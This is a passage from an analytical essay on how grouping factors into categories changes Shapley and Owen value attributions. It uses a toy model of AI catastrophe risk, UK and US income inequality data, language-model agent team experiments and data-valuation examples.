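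Dehez acknowledges that the independence assumption is a limitation, and it fits open-weights release badly. Published parameters harm nobody without another factor, such as an attacker or a flaw in the model. Independence would better suit separate hazards, such as an engineered pandemic and a power grid failure, provided they didn't share causes.

Dehez also covers an intermediate case in which each player multiplies the payoff. Suppose each of the five factors doubles the risk, so that all five together multiply it by 32. From a baseline of 1, the total increase is 31, and each of the 31 interaction terms is 1. Sixteen of them involve three or more factors. W gets 20% of the total without grouping, 17.6% under misuse and 19.4% under either of the other placements. Grouping changes W's share less here than in the invented model, because W also has a term of its own and a pair term with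 each of the other four factors.

### What removing open-weights release would achieve

If nobody published model weights, the terms WG, WMS and WMR would disappear, and the risk would fall from 40 to 12. This 28-unit reduction is the same in every taxonomy because it depends only on the risk with all the factors and the risk with all but W.

| Factor removed | Reduction in risk | Percentage of total | Owen share across the three taxonomies |
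|---|---|---|---|
| W | 28 | 70% | 9 to 12 |
| M | 28 | 70% | 11 to 13 |
| S | 12 | 30% | 3 to 4 |
| G | 12 | 30% | 8 |
| R | 16 | 40% | 5 to 8 |

The reductions add up to 96 units, or 240% of the risk, for the same reason that the two causes of PKU add up to 200%, so they cannot serve as shares of a total. But anyone deciding whether to restrict open-weights release needs to know how much risk the restriction would prevent, which is 28 units. Naudot and colleagues compare several measures and find that only the reduction always matches the effect of removing a single factor, so they suggest it for direct decisions about individual factors.

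The difference matters most for weak DNA screening (S), which has the smallest share in every taxonomy, 3 or 4 units. Fixing it would prevent 12 catastrophes per 1,000 futures, as many as solving misalignment would. If the fix were cheap, screening could well be the best place to start, but ranking the factors by Owen share would put it last.

Reductions also depend on which other fixes are already in place. Once DNA screening works, ending open-weights release prevents 16 catastrophes per 1,000 futures instead of 28, because screening has already removed the WMS term.

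The figure of 28 also applies only if all developers stop publishing capable models. The *Beam Model Technical Report* compares Beam on biological tests with twelve open models, including Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. If models like these already give attackers most of the help they need, a company that kept one more model private would prevent very little harm.

### Reporting a range or an average

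An analyst who can't decide between the three taxonomies could report that open-weights release accounts for 22.5% to 30% of the modelled risk. The range accurately shows the effect of grouping, but readers usually expect a range to express uncertainty about the world. The model contains no such uncertainty, since all 31 estimates are fixed, and no observation could narrow the range.

Real estimates would also be uncertain. Suppose WMS could be anything from 2 to 40 units, with W under misuse and the other terms unchanged. W's percentage of the total would then range from about 19% to 27%. Moving W from misuse to misalignment changes its percentage about as much as this twentyfold uncertainty in one of the largest terms does.

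Reporting a separate range for each of the five factors can also mislead. The factors' highest Owen values across the three taxonomies are 12, 13, 4, 8 and 8, which add up to 45, and their lowest add up to 36. No taxonomy produces either combination. Readers can see which shares occur together only if the analyst prints each taxonomy's complete row.

A range also covers only the taxonomies that someone has thought of. The three used here always put weak DNA screening under misuse, but it is also a condition in which people use AI, so it could go under structural risk. If S joins R there, W gets 8 units when placed under misuse, 10 under misalignment and 8 under structural risk, and it is not the largest factor in any of these cases.

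The five factors can be grouped into categories in 52 ways. Across these taxonomies, W's share ranges from 8 units (20%) to 14 (35%). It reaches 14 when M, S and R are in one category and W is in another. This grouping would make sense to someone who separates features of the model and its release from conditions in the outside world.

With equal weights, W's average over the three placements is (9 + 12 + 11) / 3 = 10.67 units, and M's is 11.67. M's average is higher even though W comes first in one of the taxonomies. W's average also differs from its share in each of the three.

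Equal weights are hard to justify when published taxonomies place release under misuse more often than under other categories. An analyst who gave misuse a weight of 80% and the other two placements 10% each would get 9.5 units for W, which is below the ungrouped share of 10. The average with equal weights is above 10, so the choice of weights can determine whether grouping seems to raise or lower the importance of release.

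W's average share over all 52 taxonomies, weighted equally, would be exactly its Shapley value of 10 units, by the theorem in *The Shapley Value, the Owen Value, and the Veil of Ignorance*. The theorem doesn't cover an average over the three placements, because they always keep M and S together.

Averages of category totals are harder to interpret. The misuse total averages 18 units over the three placements, but it includes open-weights release in only one of them. An analyst could avoid this problem by reporting W separately and leaving it out of the category totals. The totals for misuse, misalignment and structural risk would then be 15, 8 and 8 with W placed under misuse, 14, 8 and 6 with W under misalignment, and 16, 8 and 5 with W under structural risk. These totals vary far less than those that include W, and the remaining variation comes only from re-division.

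## Household income data divided under different groupings

Economists have used several groupings to divide income inequality among its factors, which are sources of income such as wages, dividends and state pensions. A household survey records how much each household gets from each source, so an economist can calculate v for every combination of sources instead of inventing it.

### Inequality as the total

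The usual measure of income inequality is the Gini index, which is half the average gap between two households' incomes, divided by the mean income. It is 0 if every household has the same income and close to 1 if one household has everything. To divide the index among income sources, economists take v(S) to be the Gini index when only the sources in S create differences between households.

Adding an income source can reduce v, here the Gini index. In a three-person example from Chantreuil and Trannoy, the index is 0.22 for social allowances alone but about 0.2 for allowances, wages and capital income together. Differences in one source can offset differences in another, so interaction terms between income sources are often negative.

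In 1982, the economist Anthony Shorrocks took a different approach, listing six conditions for a rule that divides inequality among income sources. One condition is that a source's contribution must not depend on how many other sources the analyst distinguishes. The only rule that meets all six gives each source a share equal to its covariance with total income divided by the variance of total income, whichever inequality index the analyst uses. Chantreuil and Trannoy find it implausible that the shares are the same for every index, because some indices react more than others to differences among the rich. In their example, two sources differ only in how they divide money between the two richest of ten people. The more unequal source gets nearly 60% of total inequality under Shorrocks's rule, but 52% under a common way of splitting the Gini index.

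They therefore apply the Shapley value to whichever index the analyst has chosen. With the variance, this gives the same result as Shorrocks's rule. The variance of a sum has one term for each source and one for each pair, so there are no interactions of three or more sources, and the Owen value would give the same shares under any grouping. The Gini index does have such interactions, and the shares depend on how finely the analyst splits the other sources. In the three-person example, merging capital income and allowances into one source almost doubles the contribution of wages.

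This problem led economists to use grouped values. According to Sastre and Trannoy, Chantreuil and Trannoy (1997) and Shorrocks (1999) were the first to apply the Owen value to inequality. Under the Owen value, splitting welfare benefits more finely does not change labour income's share, but splitting market income more finely can, so the Owen value meets only a weaker version of Shorrocks's condition.

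### Splitting the other sources

Sastre and Trannoy tested these rules on the UK's Family Expenditure Survey for 1995 and the US Current Population Survey for March 1994. They used household income before tax, without adjusting for household size. In the British data, earnings from wages and self-employment made up 71.8% of income, capital income 11.4%, and transfers 16.8%. Transfers included state benefits and private payments, such as money from other households.

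Dividing inequality among income sources first requires deciding what it means for a source to be absent. The *zero* method removes the income from that source. The *equalised* method gives every household the average amount from it, which keeps total income the same but removes the differences in that source between households. A benefit that pays everyone the same amount contributes nothing to inequality under the equalised method, but its share is negative under the zero method because removing it makes the remaining incomes more unequal relative to their mean.

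The two methods give very different ungrouped Shapley shares for the UK:

| | Share of income | Share of inequality, equalised | Share of inequality, zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earnings | 71.8% | 83.6% | 24.9% |
| Capital income | 11.4% | 11.8% | 60.9% |
| Transfers | 16.8% | 4.6% | 14.2% |

When the absent sources are equalised, the Gini index is that of the remaining sources multiplied by their share of total income. A small source therefore has a small effect when it is the only one present, however unevenly households receive it. The zero method does not scale the index by income share, which probably explains why it attributes over half of the inequality to capital income, a source that makes up about a tenth of total income.

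Next, Sastre and Trannoy varied how finely they split market income (earnings and capital income). They treated transfers as a single source and used the same incomes in every row.

| Market income counted as | UK, equalised | UK, zero | US, equalised | US, zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One source | 5.5% | 47.2% | 9.8% | 69.1% |
| Earnings and capital income | 4.6% | 14.2% | 8.8% | 32.2% |
| Wages, self-employment and capital income | 4.1% | −2.5% | 8.4% | 12.3% |

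Under the zero method, transfers in the UK either account for almost half of total inequality or slightly reduce it, depending only on how many kinds of market income the analyst lists. The first two rows also show the size of the three-way interaction. When earnings and capital income are merged, transfers receive half of the interaction term instead of a third, so their share changes by a sixth of that term. For the UK, this change is 0.9 percentage points with the equalised method and 33 points with the zero method. The term is therefore about 5% of total inequality with the equalised method and about 198% with the zero method, where large negative terms offset it.

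Splitting transfers has similar effects. When earnings and capital income are listed separately, the share of British transfers is 4.6% as one source, but a combined 5.5% when Sastre and Trannoy divide them into *replacement transfers* (mainly state pensions and unemployment benefits) and other transfers. In the US data, the same split lowers the share of earnings from 81.2% to 80.8% with the equalised method, and from about zero to −15.4% with the zero method.

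A source's share usually falls when the analyst splits the other sources, but the share attributed to British wages rises from 65.9% to 66.5% when transfers are split in two. Sastre and Trannoy adopt the equalised method largely because its results are more stable, a practical reason that doesn't determine what "absent" should mean.

### Owen and nested shares

To compare the grouped rules, Sastre and Trannoy put earnings and capital income in one category and the two kinds of transfers in the other. The table shows percentages of total inequality, calculated with the equalised method.

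| | UK ungrouped | UK Owen | UK nested | US ungrouped | US Owen | US nested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earnings | 83.1 | 83.1 | 89.0 | 80.8 | 80.7 | 89.0 |
| Capital income | 11.4 | 11.4 | 5.5 | 9.8 | 9.5 | 1.1 |
| Replacement transfers | 3.2 | 3.2 | 3.8 | 6.5 | 6.9 | 8.2 |
| Other transfers | 2.3 | 2.3 | 1.7 | 2.9 | 3.0 | 1.6 |

The Owen shares match the ungrouped Shapley shares to one decimal place in the UK and differ from them by at most 0.4 percentage points in the US. The nested value gives very different results, especially for American capital income, which gets 1.1% instead of 9.5%.

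The two grouped rules differ because earnings and capital income interact differently with transfers. The Owen value gives each source half of its own interaction with transfers, while the nested value splits the category's whole gain or loss from transfers equally between the two sources. For earnings, the gap between the rules is therefore a quarter of the difference between the earnings-transfers interaction and the capital-transfers interaction. In the UK the gap is 5.9 points, so the earnings interaction must be about 24 points lower than the capital interaction. In the US it must be about 33 points lower.

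Transfers go largely to households with low earnings, so they offset differences in earnings, but they seem to offset differences in capital income much less. The nested value still assigns half of this effect to capital income, which lowers capital income's share. Sastre and Trannoy still prefer the nested value because they have doubts about mixtures such as capital income plus transfers, although those mixtures are easy to calculate from household data.

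In *Axiomatic arguments for decomposing goodness of fit*, Huettner and Sunder (2012) criticise the nested value for giving shares to null factors. Capital income is not a null factor, because it contributes to inequality, but its low nested share comes from the same equal split.

Sastre and Trannoy also tried a version of the nested value that equalises absent sources only within the same category. Its advantage is that dividing market income among its sources requires no data on transfers, but capital income then gets −2.9% in the UK and −7.3% in the US. They consider this odd and reject the method.

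The close match between Owen and ungrouped shares depends partly on how the tree groups the sources. With four sources in two pairs, the Owen value divides the four-way term equally, as the Shapley value does. Only the four three-way terms can cause a difference, and their effects cancel if the terms are equal. They must be nearly equal in the British data.

Other data can give a larger difference even with two pairs. Chantreuil and Trannoy calculate an example with three people and the zero method, in which labour and capital income form one category and means-tested benefits and family allowances the other. The Gini index is 0.057. Means-tested benefits contribute 0.055 of it under the Shapley value but only 0.024 under the Owen value. (The article prints the Owen figure with a minus sign, but the shares add up to the total only if it is positive.)

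### Three income trees

Sastre and Trannoy then changed the categories, applying the nested value to ten income sources grouped in three different trees. The first tree separates market income from transfers. The other two put replacement transfers with income linked to work. The second also puts private pensions next to replacement transfers, while the third puts private pensions with other capital income.

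Replacement transfers contribute 3.8% of inequality when they count as transfers and −1.8% when they count as income linked to production. The share for private pensions ranges from 4.9% to 7.6% across the groupings, and the share for other capital income from 0.6% to 2.3%. The shares for each kind of earnings hardly change. These figures are probably for the UK, where replacement transfers also contributed 3.8% in the four-source calculation.

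Sastre and Trannoy think no ideal tree exists, and they seem unsure how much the choice of tree matters. In their introduction, they call the differences between trees "not that great", but after presenting the results they write that the importance of the choice "can be hardly overestimated". Both statements are understandable, because a change of 5.6 points is small compared with total inequality but determines whether state pensions and unemployment benefits seem to increase inequality or reduce it. Someone could therefore choose a tree to support either conclusion.

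They did not repeat the exercise with the Owen value, but their four-source results for the UK allow a rough estimate. Splitting transfers into two sources lowers the ungrouped shares of earnings and capital income by a total of 0.9 percentage points. This drop is a sixth of the sum of three interaction terms, which combine both kinds of transfers with earnings, with capital income or with both, so the sum is about 5.4% of total inequality. If replacement transfers were grouped with earnings and capital income, their share would fall below its ungrouped value by a twelfth of that sum, or about half a point.

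The Owen share of replacement transfers would thus fall from 3.2% to roughly 2.7% but stay positive. Other transfers, now alone in their category, would rise from 2.3% to roughly 3.6%. The estimate uses fewer sources than the three trees, so the comparison with the nested value is approximate. It still suggests that most of the 5.6-point change came from the nested value's equal split rather than from the regrouping alone. But the Owen value still depends on the choice of tree, since the share of other transfers would increase by more than half.

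The nested shares changed even more when Sastre and Trannoy added taxes to the tree and divided the inequality of after-tax income. The share of capital income fell from 5.5% to −2.7% in the UK and from 1.1% to −9.0% in the US, while the share of British earnings rose from 89.0% to 111.8%. The figures could not be expected to match, because the total being divided had changed. But the share of taxes was only 1.1% in the UK and −0.8% in the US, so few readers would guess that including taxes had changed the sign of capital income's share.

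### Grouped variables in a wage study

Huettner and Sunder used the Owen value to divide a different kind of total, the explained part of the variation in wages. They had 2006 data on 850 employed German men without disabilities. A regression predicted the logarithm of each man's hourly pay from 31 variables in seven groups. The value v(S) is the fraction of the variation that a regression explains using only the variables in S. With all 31 variables, v(S) is 0.501.

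Education and cognitive ability account for 33.2% of the explained variation, region for 16.2%, firm size for 14.7% and years with the same employer for 14.3%. Labour market experience accounts for 11%, industry for 5.5% and marriage for 5%.

Most of these groups have a better justification than the categories of an income tree. Experience, for example, has two variables, the number of years and its square, and the square allows the effect of an extra year to decline. Region needs 14 variables because each can only record whether a man lives in a particular place. The variables in such a group are parts of one description, like the two dietary ingredients in the PKU example.

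The division inside a group can be harder to interpret. The education group contains years of schooling, a score on a short cognitive test, and the product of the two. Schooling gets 21.9% of the explained variation, the product 8.3% and the score 3%. To calculate these shares, Huettner and Sunder also need regressions that include the product but leave out both schooling and the score. Men with more schooling tend to have a higher product, so in those regressions the product can predict wages partly because it reflects schooling. In the full regression, however, its coefficient is negative.

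Huettner and Sunder estimated the sampling uncertainty by recalculating the shares on 5,000 random resamples of the data. The 90% interval for education and ability runs from 14% to 20% of the variation in log wages and doesn't overlap with any other group's interval. But every resample used the same seven groups, so the intervals don't include uncertainty about the grouping. The results table also gives no ungrouped shares, so readers can't tell from it how much the grouping affected the results.

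### From incomes to a catastrophe

The income data let us test the rules on value functions that were not designed to make grouping look important. For a catastrophe that has never happened, there is no survey from which to calculate v, and there are no past cases to resample to see how precise the shares are.

Even income surveys don't show what would happen if a source of income disappeared. Sastre and Trannoy's calculation removes the differences in state pensions and leaves all other incomes unchanged, although people with smaller pensions might work longer or save more. They acknowledge that transfers depend on earnings and that a finer division of income would have the same problem. Such reactions could matter just as much in a model of AI risk. If nobody published model weights, for example, malicious actors might try harder to steal them.

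The gap between the zero and equalised methods is probably the most useful warning for risk analysts. The choice between these methods changed the share of British capital income by 49 points, while the Owen grouping left that share the same to one decimal place. In a risk analysis, the absence of open-weights release could mean that no open models exist, or that developers keep only the most capable models private. The choice between these counterfactuals may affect the shares more than the choice of taxonomy does.

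The size of the grouping effect in the income data is a poor guide to its size for AI risk. The three-way term was about 5% of British inequality under the equalised method, whereas three-way terms made up 60% of the risk in the invented AI model, because its largest harms needed three conditions at once. Catastrophes might well be more like the model than like household incomes, since safeguards often mean that several things must go wrong together. Income data can't confirm this, because it is a claim about how disasters happen.

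### Decompositions called "Shapley–Owen"

Many recent studies use methods that carry Owen's name, but not all of them use categories. *A Practitioner’s Note on the Shapley-Owen-Shorrocks Decomposition* (Audoly, McGee and colleagues, 2025), a Federal Reserve Bank of New York staff report, lists more than a dozen economic studies that use this decomposition. Its own formula is the ordinary Shapley value, and none of its worked examples has categories. It cites Owen for cases where a group of inputs moves together, such as all the prices in an economic model.

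Audoly and colleagues also suggest grouping inputs to save computing time, because each additional input doubles the number of combinations. But merging inputs can change the other inputs' shares, as it did for British transfers. Using the Owen value to divide a merged group's total among its members would take more calculation.

Other studies use the name more strictly. In *Decompositions of inequality measures from the perspective of the Shapley–Owen value* (2022), the income sources form a real hierarchy, in which each primary source contains secondary ones. The article separates each secondary source's share into its own contribution and a weighted sum of its pairwise interactions with other sources. *Group Shapley Value and Counterfactual Simulations in a Structural Model* (2024) also uses categories but gives shares only to whole groups.

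The term "two-stage" can be equally misleading. Abatemarco, Autiero and Avossa (2026), in *Drivers of Cross-Country GDP Inequality in Europe*, use a two-stage method on data from 17 countries. They first apply the Shapley value to separate the effect of population size from that of GDP per person, then use Shorrocks's 1982 rule to divide the inequality in GDP per person among components such as wages and profits. Neither stage is an Owen calculation. The surest way to identify an Owen calculation is to check that none of the combinations it uses splits more than one category.

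## Computer experiments with grouped attributions

An analyst can test what happens when a factor is absent from a computer system by removing it and running the system again. The factors are usually the inputs of a prediction model, such as a patient's symptoms, or the members of a team of AI agents. The total to be divided among them is the model's output or the team's success rate. Researchers can run all 31 combinations of five agents, which nobody can do for the five causes of a catastrophe. Computer experiments can therefore test how much grouping changes the shares when v is measured.

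### Teams of language-model agents

In *Agents That Matter*, Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave teams of language-model agents tasks from four benchmarks: crafting items in a Minecraft-like game (PlanCraft), office work (WorkBench), research questions about a fixed set of documents (BrowseComp-Plus) and programming problems (LiveCodeBench). Each team had four or five workers with different roles. The workers didn't communicate in the *independent* pattern and shared their findings in the *decentralized* pattern. The *centralized* pattern added an orchestrator, an agent that assigns subtasks and writes the final answer. The *hybrid* pattern had an orchestrator and let the workers talk to each other.

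The researchers changed agents in four ways: removing an agent, asking a language model to judge what would have happened without that agent, replacing the model the agent ran on, or rewriting the agent's instructions with an automatic optimiser. They then calculated each agent's share under several rules: the Shapley value, the Owen value, leave-one-out (the effect of changing one agent in the full team) and the Myerson value (a Shapley value that counts joint effects only among agents linked by communication).

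The rules mostly ranked the agents alike. Lu and colleagues compared the rankings using rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. They averaged the correlations over the communication patterns for each benchmark and type of change. The averages among the Shapley, Owen and Myerson values ranged from 0.76 to 1.0.

But much of this agreement follows from the definitions. For the Owen value, the workers form one category and the orchestrator another. Without an orchestrator, all the agents share a category, so the Owen value equals the Shapley value whatever the agents do. The Myerson value also equals the Shapley value in every pattern except the centralized one, because the researchers treat all the agents as directly linked in the other three. Three pairs of rules and four patterns make twelve comparisons, and seven of them had to give exactly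 1.

The lowest average correlation, 0.76, is between the Shapley and Owen values on BrowseComp-Plus after the researchers rewrote the agents' instructions. The correlation was 0.36 in the centralized pattern, 0.92 in the hybrid pattern and 1.00 in the decentralized pattern, where no other result was possible. It also fell to 0.40 in one setting on LiveCodeBench and 0.43 in one on WorkBench, but it averages about 0.9 over all the settings with an orchestrator.

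That is still high, and some of the low figures may be noise. The low figures come from rewriting instructions or replacing models, which changed the success rate less than removal did. When the agents' effects are small and close together, a slight change in the shares can reorder them. With six agents, swapping two adjacent agents in the ranking lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.94.

### The same ranking with different shares

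Rankings can agree while the shares differ a great deal. Lu and colleagues also report how evenly each rule spreads the credit, on a scale from 0 (one agent gets everything) to 1 (all agents get the same). These are the results for removing agents in the hybrid pattern:

| Benchmark | Spread, Shapley | Spread, Owen | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| PlanCraft | 0.599 | 0.705 | 1.00 |
| WorkBench | 0.670 | 0.828 | 0.60 |
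| BrowseComp-Plus | 0.581 | 0.859 | 0.97 |
| LiveCodeBench | 0.483 | 0.470 | 0.95 |

On PlanCraft the two rankings are identical, but the Owen value spreads the credit more evenly. The orders of arrival may explain this. Suppose a team never succeeds without its orchestrator, and the orchestrator never succeeds alone. Under the Owen value, the workers arrive as a block. The orchestrator arrives after them in half of the orders, adding the team's whole success rate, and before them in the other half, adding nothing, so its share is exactly 50%.

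Under the Shapley value, the orchestrator can also arrive when only some of the workers are present. If one or two workers can do most of the job, it adds almost as much as it would if it arrived last, and its share rises above 50%. With four workers who could each do the whole job, it would get 80%, because it would add the full value unless it came first.

The BrowseComp-Plus figures fit this explanation well. Giving the orchestrator half of the credit and each of the four workers an eighth produces a spread of 0.86. If the workers are also about equal under the Shapley value, a spread of 0.581 means that the orchestrator has about 74%. By this estimate, grouping nearly doubled each worker's share, from about 6.5% to 12.5%, while the ranking hardly changed.

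LiveCodeBench is different because only one worker, the Coder, can write the program. A team needs both the Coder and the orchestrator, and the other workers add little. Most of the total comes from the interaction between these two agents, which the Owen value divides equally under any grouping. The spread barely changed, as the last row shows.

Lu and colleagues also tested whether the choice of rule mattered in practice. They changed the top-ranked agent, then the top two, and so on through the whole team, and averaged the success rates. Owen and Shapley rankings gave success rates that differed by about 0.001 on average, compared with a typical rate of 0.38. Leave-one-out did worse than Shapley by 0.004. The differences were about as small when the teams ran on other language models, for which the Owen and Shapley rankings had an average correlation of 0.85.

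This is good evidence that the choice of rule mattered little for deciding which agents to change. But the averages include the teams without an orchestrator, for which the Owen and Shapley results had to match. Every ranking starts from the same unchanged team and ends with the same fully changed one, so parts of each average are equal by design. The test also uses only the order of the agents, so it can't detect a change from 74% to 50% in the leading agent's share.

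An experiment on a small team with one essential member probably understates the effect of grouping on rankings, because an agent that every rule puts first or last makes any two rankings look more alike. If the orchestrator is far ahead, for example, it stays first even when its share falls by a third. Lu and colleagues found a related effect in a test that did not involve the Owen value. When they recalculated the Shapley values with the essential agent always present, the correlation between leave-one-out and Shapley rankings among the remaining agents fell by an average of 0.113.

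A more serious limitation is that the experiment compares one grouping with no grouping, whereas the problem with open-weights release is choosing among several plausible groupings. Two of the WorkBench agents have the same role and the same tools for customer records and email. Suppose a task needs the orchestrator and either of these two agents.

| Grouping | Orchestrator | First generalist | Second generalist |
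|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 17% | 17% |
| Generalists together | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| Orchestrator with the first generalist | 75% | 25% | 0% |

In the last row, one of two identical agents gets a quarter of the credit and the other gets none, an extreme failure of symmetry. The second generalist gets no credit because the first has already done the job if the second arrives last, and nothing can succeed until the orchestrator comes if the second arrives first. Lu and colleagues' grouping can't produce a result like this because it keeps all the workers together.

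### What it means to remove an agent

The type of change affected the results more than the choice of ranking did. Within one setting, the average success rates under the four rankings typically differed by 0.009. Within a single benchmark, the Shapley ranking's average success rate varied from 0.26 to 0.49 across types of change and communication patterns.

Removing the orchestrator did the most harm in every team that had one, with Shapley values between −0.16 and −0.34, but replacing the model it ran on changed success by only −0.04 to +0.03. The Coder showed the same pattern. In teams without an orchestrator, removing the Coder had a Shapley value of −0.62 or −0.64, while giving it better instructions added only 0.02 to 0.03. A team can therefore need an agent but gain little from improving it.

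The income data also showed why "absent" needs a careful definition. For open-weights release, it could mean publishing nothing or publishing models with better safeguards, and these differ as much as removing an agent differs from replacing its model.

It also helps to measure the change one intends to make. Lu and colleagues chose one agent in a team and rewrote its instructions. Teams succeeded 44.2% of the time when they chose the agent by the effect of removing it, compared with 48.0% (leave-one-out) and 49.1% (Shapley values) when they chose it by the effect of rewriting its instructions. This supports the earlier advice to judge a restriction on open-weights release by how much risk it would prevent.

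The ranking of factors also depends on which total is divided among them. In a team of medical agents, the agents' ranking by effect on diagnostic accuracy was almost the reverse of their ranking by effect on ethics scores. Replacing the models behind three of the agents raised the ethics score by 4 percentage points without lowering accuracy. The ranking of AI risk factors might likewise change if the total were expected deaths instead of the probability of a catastrophe.

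The experiment with a language-model judge is probably the most relevant to risks that nobody can rerun. The researchers had a model estimate how the team would have done without certain agents, instead of actually removing them. Its predictions were wrong on 30% to 52% of the PlanCraft tasks, mostly because it predicted success where the smaller team failed. In the centralized pattern, the judges ranked the combinations roughly correctly, with correlations of 0.67 to 0.80, but their estimates of the success rates were far off. More capable judges weren't consistently better.

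Human experts who imagine a world without some cause of AI risk face a similar task, though they may make different mistakes from a language model. But interaction terms are differences between estimates, so even an expert who ranks all the combinations correctly could get the terms, and therefore the shares, badly wrong.

### Symptoms and login signals

Naudot and colleagues describe two smaller cases with input features as the factors. The first is the disease model mentioned earlier, which uses six symptoms, including fever, cough and fatigue, and for which the Shapley and Owen values rank the symptoms differently. The value of a set of symptoms is the model's predicted probability of the disease when exactly those symptoms are present. Some symptoms raise this probability on their own, and others matter mainly in combination.

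The second case uses grouping to represent sources of evidence. A simple classifier is trained on synthetic data to detect bank accounts that a criminal has taken over. Its five signals are the transaction amount, an odd hour, a mismatched location, a foreign internet address and the use of a VPN (a service that hides where a user is). Naudot and colleagues put the last three in one category because they all describe a suspicious login, which changes how credit is divided.

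To illustrate how large such a change could be, suppose a classifier reports fraud only if the amount is high and at least one of three login signals is present. Without grouping, the amount gets 75% of the credit and each login signal about 8%. With the login signals in one category, the amount gets 50% and each login signal about 17%. The login signals are substitutes, like the workers in the BrowseComp-Plus teams, and the Owen value again moves credit towards them. If the classifier instead required a high amount and all three login signals, grouping would raise the amount's share from 25% to 50%.

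Naudot and colleagues chose both cases to illustrate differences between rules, so the cases show only that grouping can change a ranking or a division of credit, not how often it does. Lu and colleagues' study covers many more settings, but its grouping allows less disagreement.

Naudot and colleagues' warning against comparing scores across groupings applies to both studies. They add that a group can score highly because its members produce a strong joint effect or simply because it contains several important members. A high misuse total could likewise mean that misuse factors reinforce each other, or only that the analyst put many dangerous factors in that category.

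### Groups that come from the data

Since the attributed shares depend so much on the grouping, finding the groups automatically might seem more objective. In *Mutual information-based group explainers with coalition structure for machine learning model explanations*, Miroshnikov, Kotsiopoulos and colleagues (2021) group inputs that carry much of the same information. They work at an American financial company. US law requires lenders to give applicants the reasons for refusing them credit, so an explanation that changes whenever the lender retrains its model is a practical problem.

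In an example with three inputs, the first two are nearly identical. One model adds all three, while another doubles the first, ignores the second and adds the third, so the two models make nearly the same predictions. If an absent input is replaced with values drawn independently of the others, the second input gets as much credit as the first in one model and none in the other. The combined credit of the first two inputs is nearly the same in both models, so a score for the pair is more stable than a score for either input alone.

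Inputs that nearly duplicate each other also split the credit. If twenty inputs all reflect a person's income, each may get so little credit that it ranks below an input much less related to the outcome.

To find the groups, the method measures the statistical dependence between inputs with the *maximal information coefficient*, which also detects nonlinear relationships. It merges the most closely related inputs, then the next closest, until all of them are joined in one tree. Cutting the tree at some level gives a set of groups.

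One advantage of grouping is that it can make two common definitions of absence agree. An analyst can replace missing inputs with independent values, as in the example, or with values that usually go with the inputs that are present. Miroshnikov and colleagues prove that if the groups are independent of each other, any combination of whole groups has the same value under both definitions. Grouping also speeds up the calculation. Thirty inputs have over a billion combinations, but with six groups of five, a two-stage rule needs only about 2,000 to divide the credit within one group.

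This approach also suits the best argument for using the Owen value on causes, which is that the factors in a category tend to arise together, because statistical dependence directly measures that tendency. But someone still has to decide where to cut the tree, and a lower or higher cut gives different categories. Someone also has to decide what the tree represents, since Miroshnikov and colleagues allow it to represent dependence, meaning or a mixture of both.

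*Shapley Sets* (2023) groups inputs that interact in the model, instead of finding groups in the data. Its method, recursive function decomposition, tests whether blocks of inputs interact and keeps splitting them until it finds the individual inputs that do. Each group gets a single score.

If no interaction crosses a boundary between categories, grouping does not change the factors' attributed shares. In that case, m = 1 for every term in the 1/(m × k) rule, so each factor's Owen value equals its Shapley value. A category's total is the risk that it produces by itself.

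Grouping factors by statistical dependence and grouping them by function decomposition can give opposite answers. In PKU, people who don't know that they have the mutation eat phenylalanine like everyone else, so the gene and the diet are statistically unrelated and a method based on dependence would separate them. Function decomposition would group them together, because neither has any effect alone. An analyst who uses an algorithm therefore still has to choose the basis for grouping the factors.

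*ShapBPT* (2026) groups the pixels of an image by starting from small regions and repeatedly merging similar neighbours, which produces a tree that follows the shapes in the picture. A multi-level version of the Owen value then divides the credit down the tree. The method is meant to outline whole objects without testing every pixel separately.

The image tree is the least useful of these methods for an analyst of AI risk, because risk factors have no positions and therefore no neighbours. An analyst could group them by the similarity of their written descriptions, but harms with similar descriptions don't necessarily arise together.

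Function decomposition needs a value function but no records of past catastrophes, so it would work on an invented or expert-made model. In the five-factor AI model, open-weights release interacts with misaligned goals, with racing, and jointly with malicious actors and weak DNA screening. Because these interactions connect all five factors, the method would put them in one category. Open-weights release would get its Shapley value of 10 units, and there would be no separate totals for misuse, misalignment or structural risk. Models built from expert estimates would probably also produce a single category for almost any list of factors, since small errors in the estimates create small interactions among them.

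The method based on dependence is more promising than it first appears, because it needs data on the factors but none on the harm. Researchers could check, for example, whether developers publish more model weights when competitors are also rushing out new models. If so, that would be a reason to group open-weights release with racing under structural risk. The difficulty is that a bank has records on many thousands of customers, while the AI industry has a single history of a few years, in which nearly everything has grown at once.

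### Splitting a group to raise its payment

When money depends on the shares, people have a reason to choose the grouping that pays them most. Lee and colleagues describe a "shell company attack", in which a data supplier increases its payment by splitting its data among several registered suppliers. This works because the usual valuation treats each registered supplier as a single player.

Suppose one batch of data improves a model by 50 points, two batches by 75 and three by 87.5. Supplier A has one batch and supplier B has two.

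| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| B registers as one supplier | 31.25 | 56.25 |
| B registers as two suppliers | 29.17 | 58.33 |

Counting B as two suppliers instead of one raises its share by 2.08 points at A's expense, although the data are the same. The gain comes from the three-way interaction term, which is 87.5 − 3 × 75 + 3 × 50 = 12.5. B gets half of that term as one supplier and two thirds as two, and the difference of one sixth is 2.08 points. The pair terms do not affect the split between A and B, as with the Owen value.

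Lee and colleagues prove that splitting raises the expected payment whenever the value of data meets a condition economists call *prudence*. For data points of the same kind, the condition is that this three-way term is positive no matter how many other points are already present. Many learning systems meet it because the benefit of more data shrinks quickly at first and more slowly later. If the term were negative, as when either half of a category is enough to cause a harm, splitting would lower the total.

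To fix this, they calculate the Shapley value of every data point and add up the values in each group. They show that this is the only method that meets five conditions. Four adapt Shapley's conditions to groups. The fifth, *faithfulness*, requires that a group's value stay the same however anyone divides the rest of the data. In a demonstration, the usual valuation of one group fell as another group split into more parts, while the new valuation didn't change.

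In the example, the remedy gives A 29.17 and B 58.33 whether or not B splits. It always treats B as if it had split, so B no longer has a reason to do so, and A gets the lower amount even if B stays whole.

Adding up good estimates for single data points can also be slow, because the number of model evaluations grows roughly with the square of the number of points. With Lee and colleagues' faster method, it grows only a little faster than the number of points, but the method assumes that removing one point from a large dataset hardly changes the result. That would be false for risk factors, since removing open-weights release from the AI model eliminates 70% of the risk. An analyst with only five factors doesn't need the faster method, because they can calculate the Shapley values exactly.

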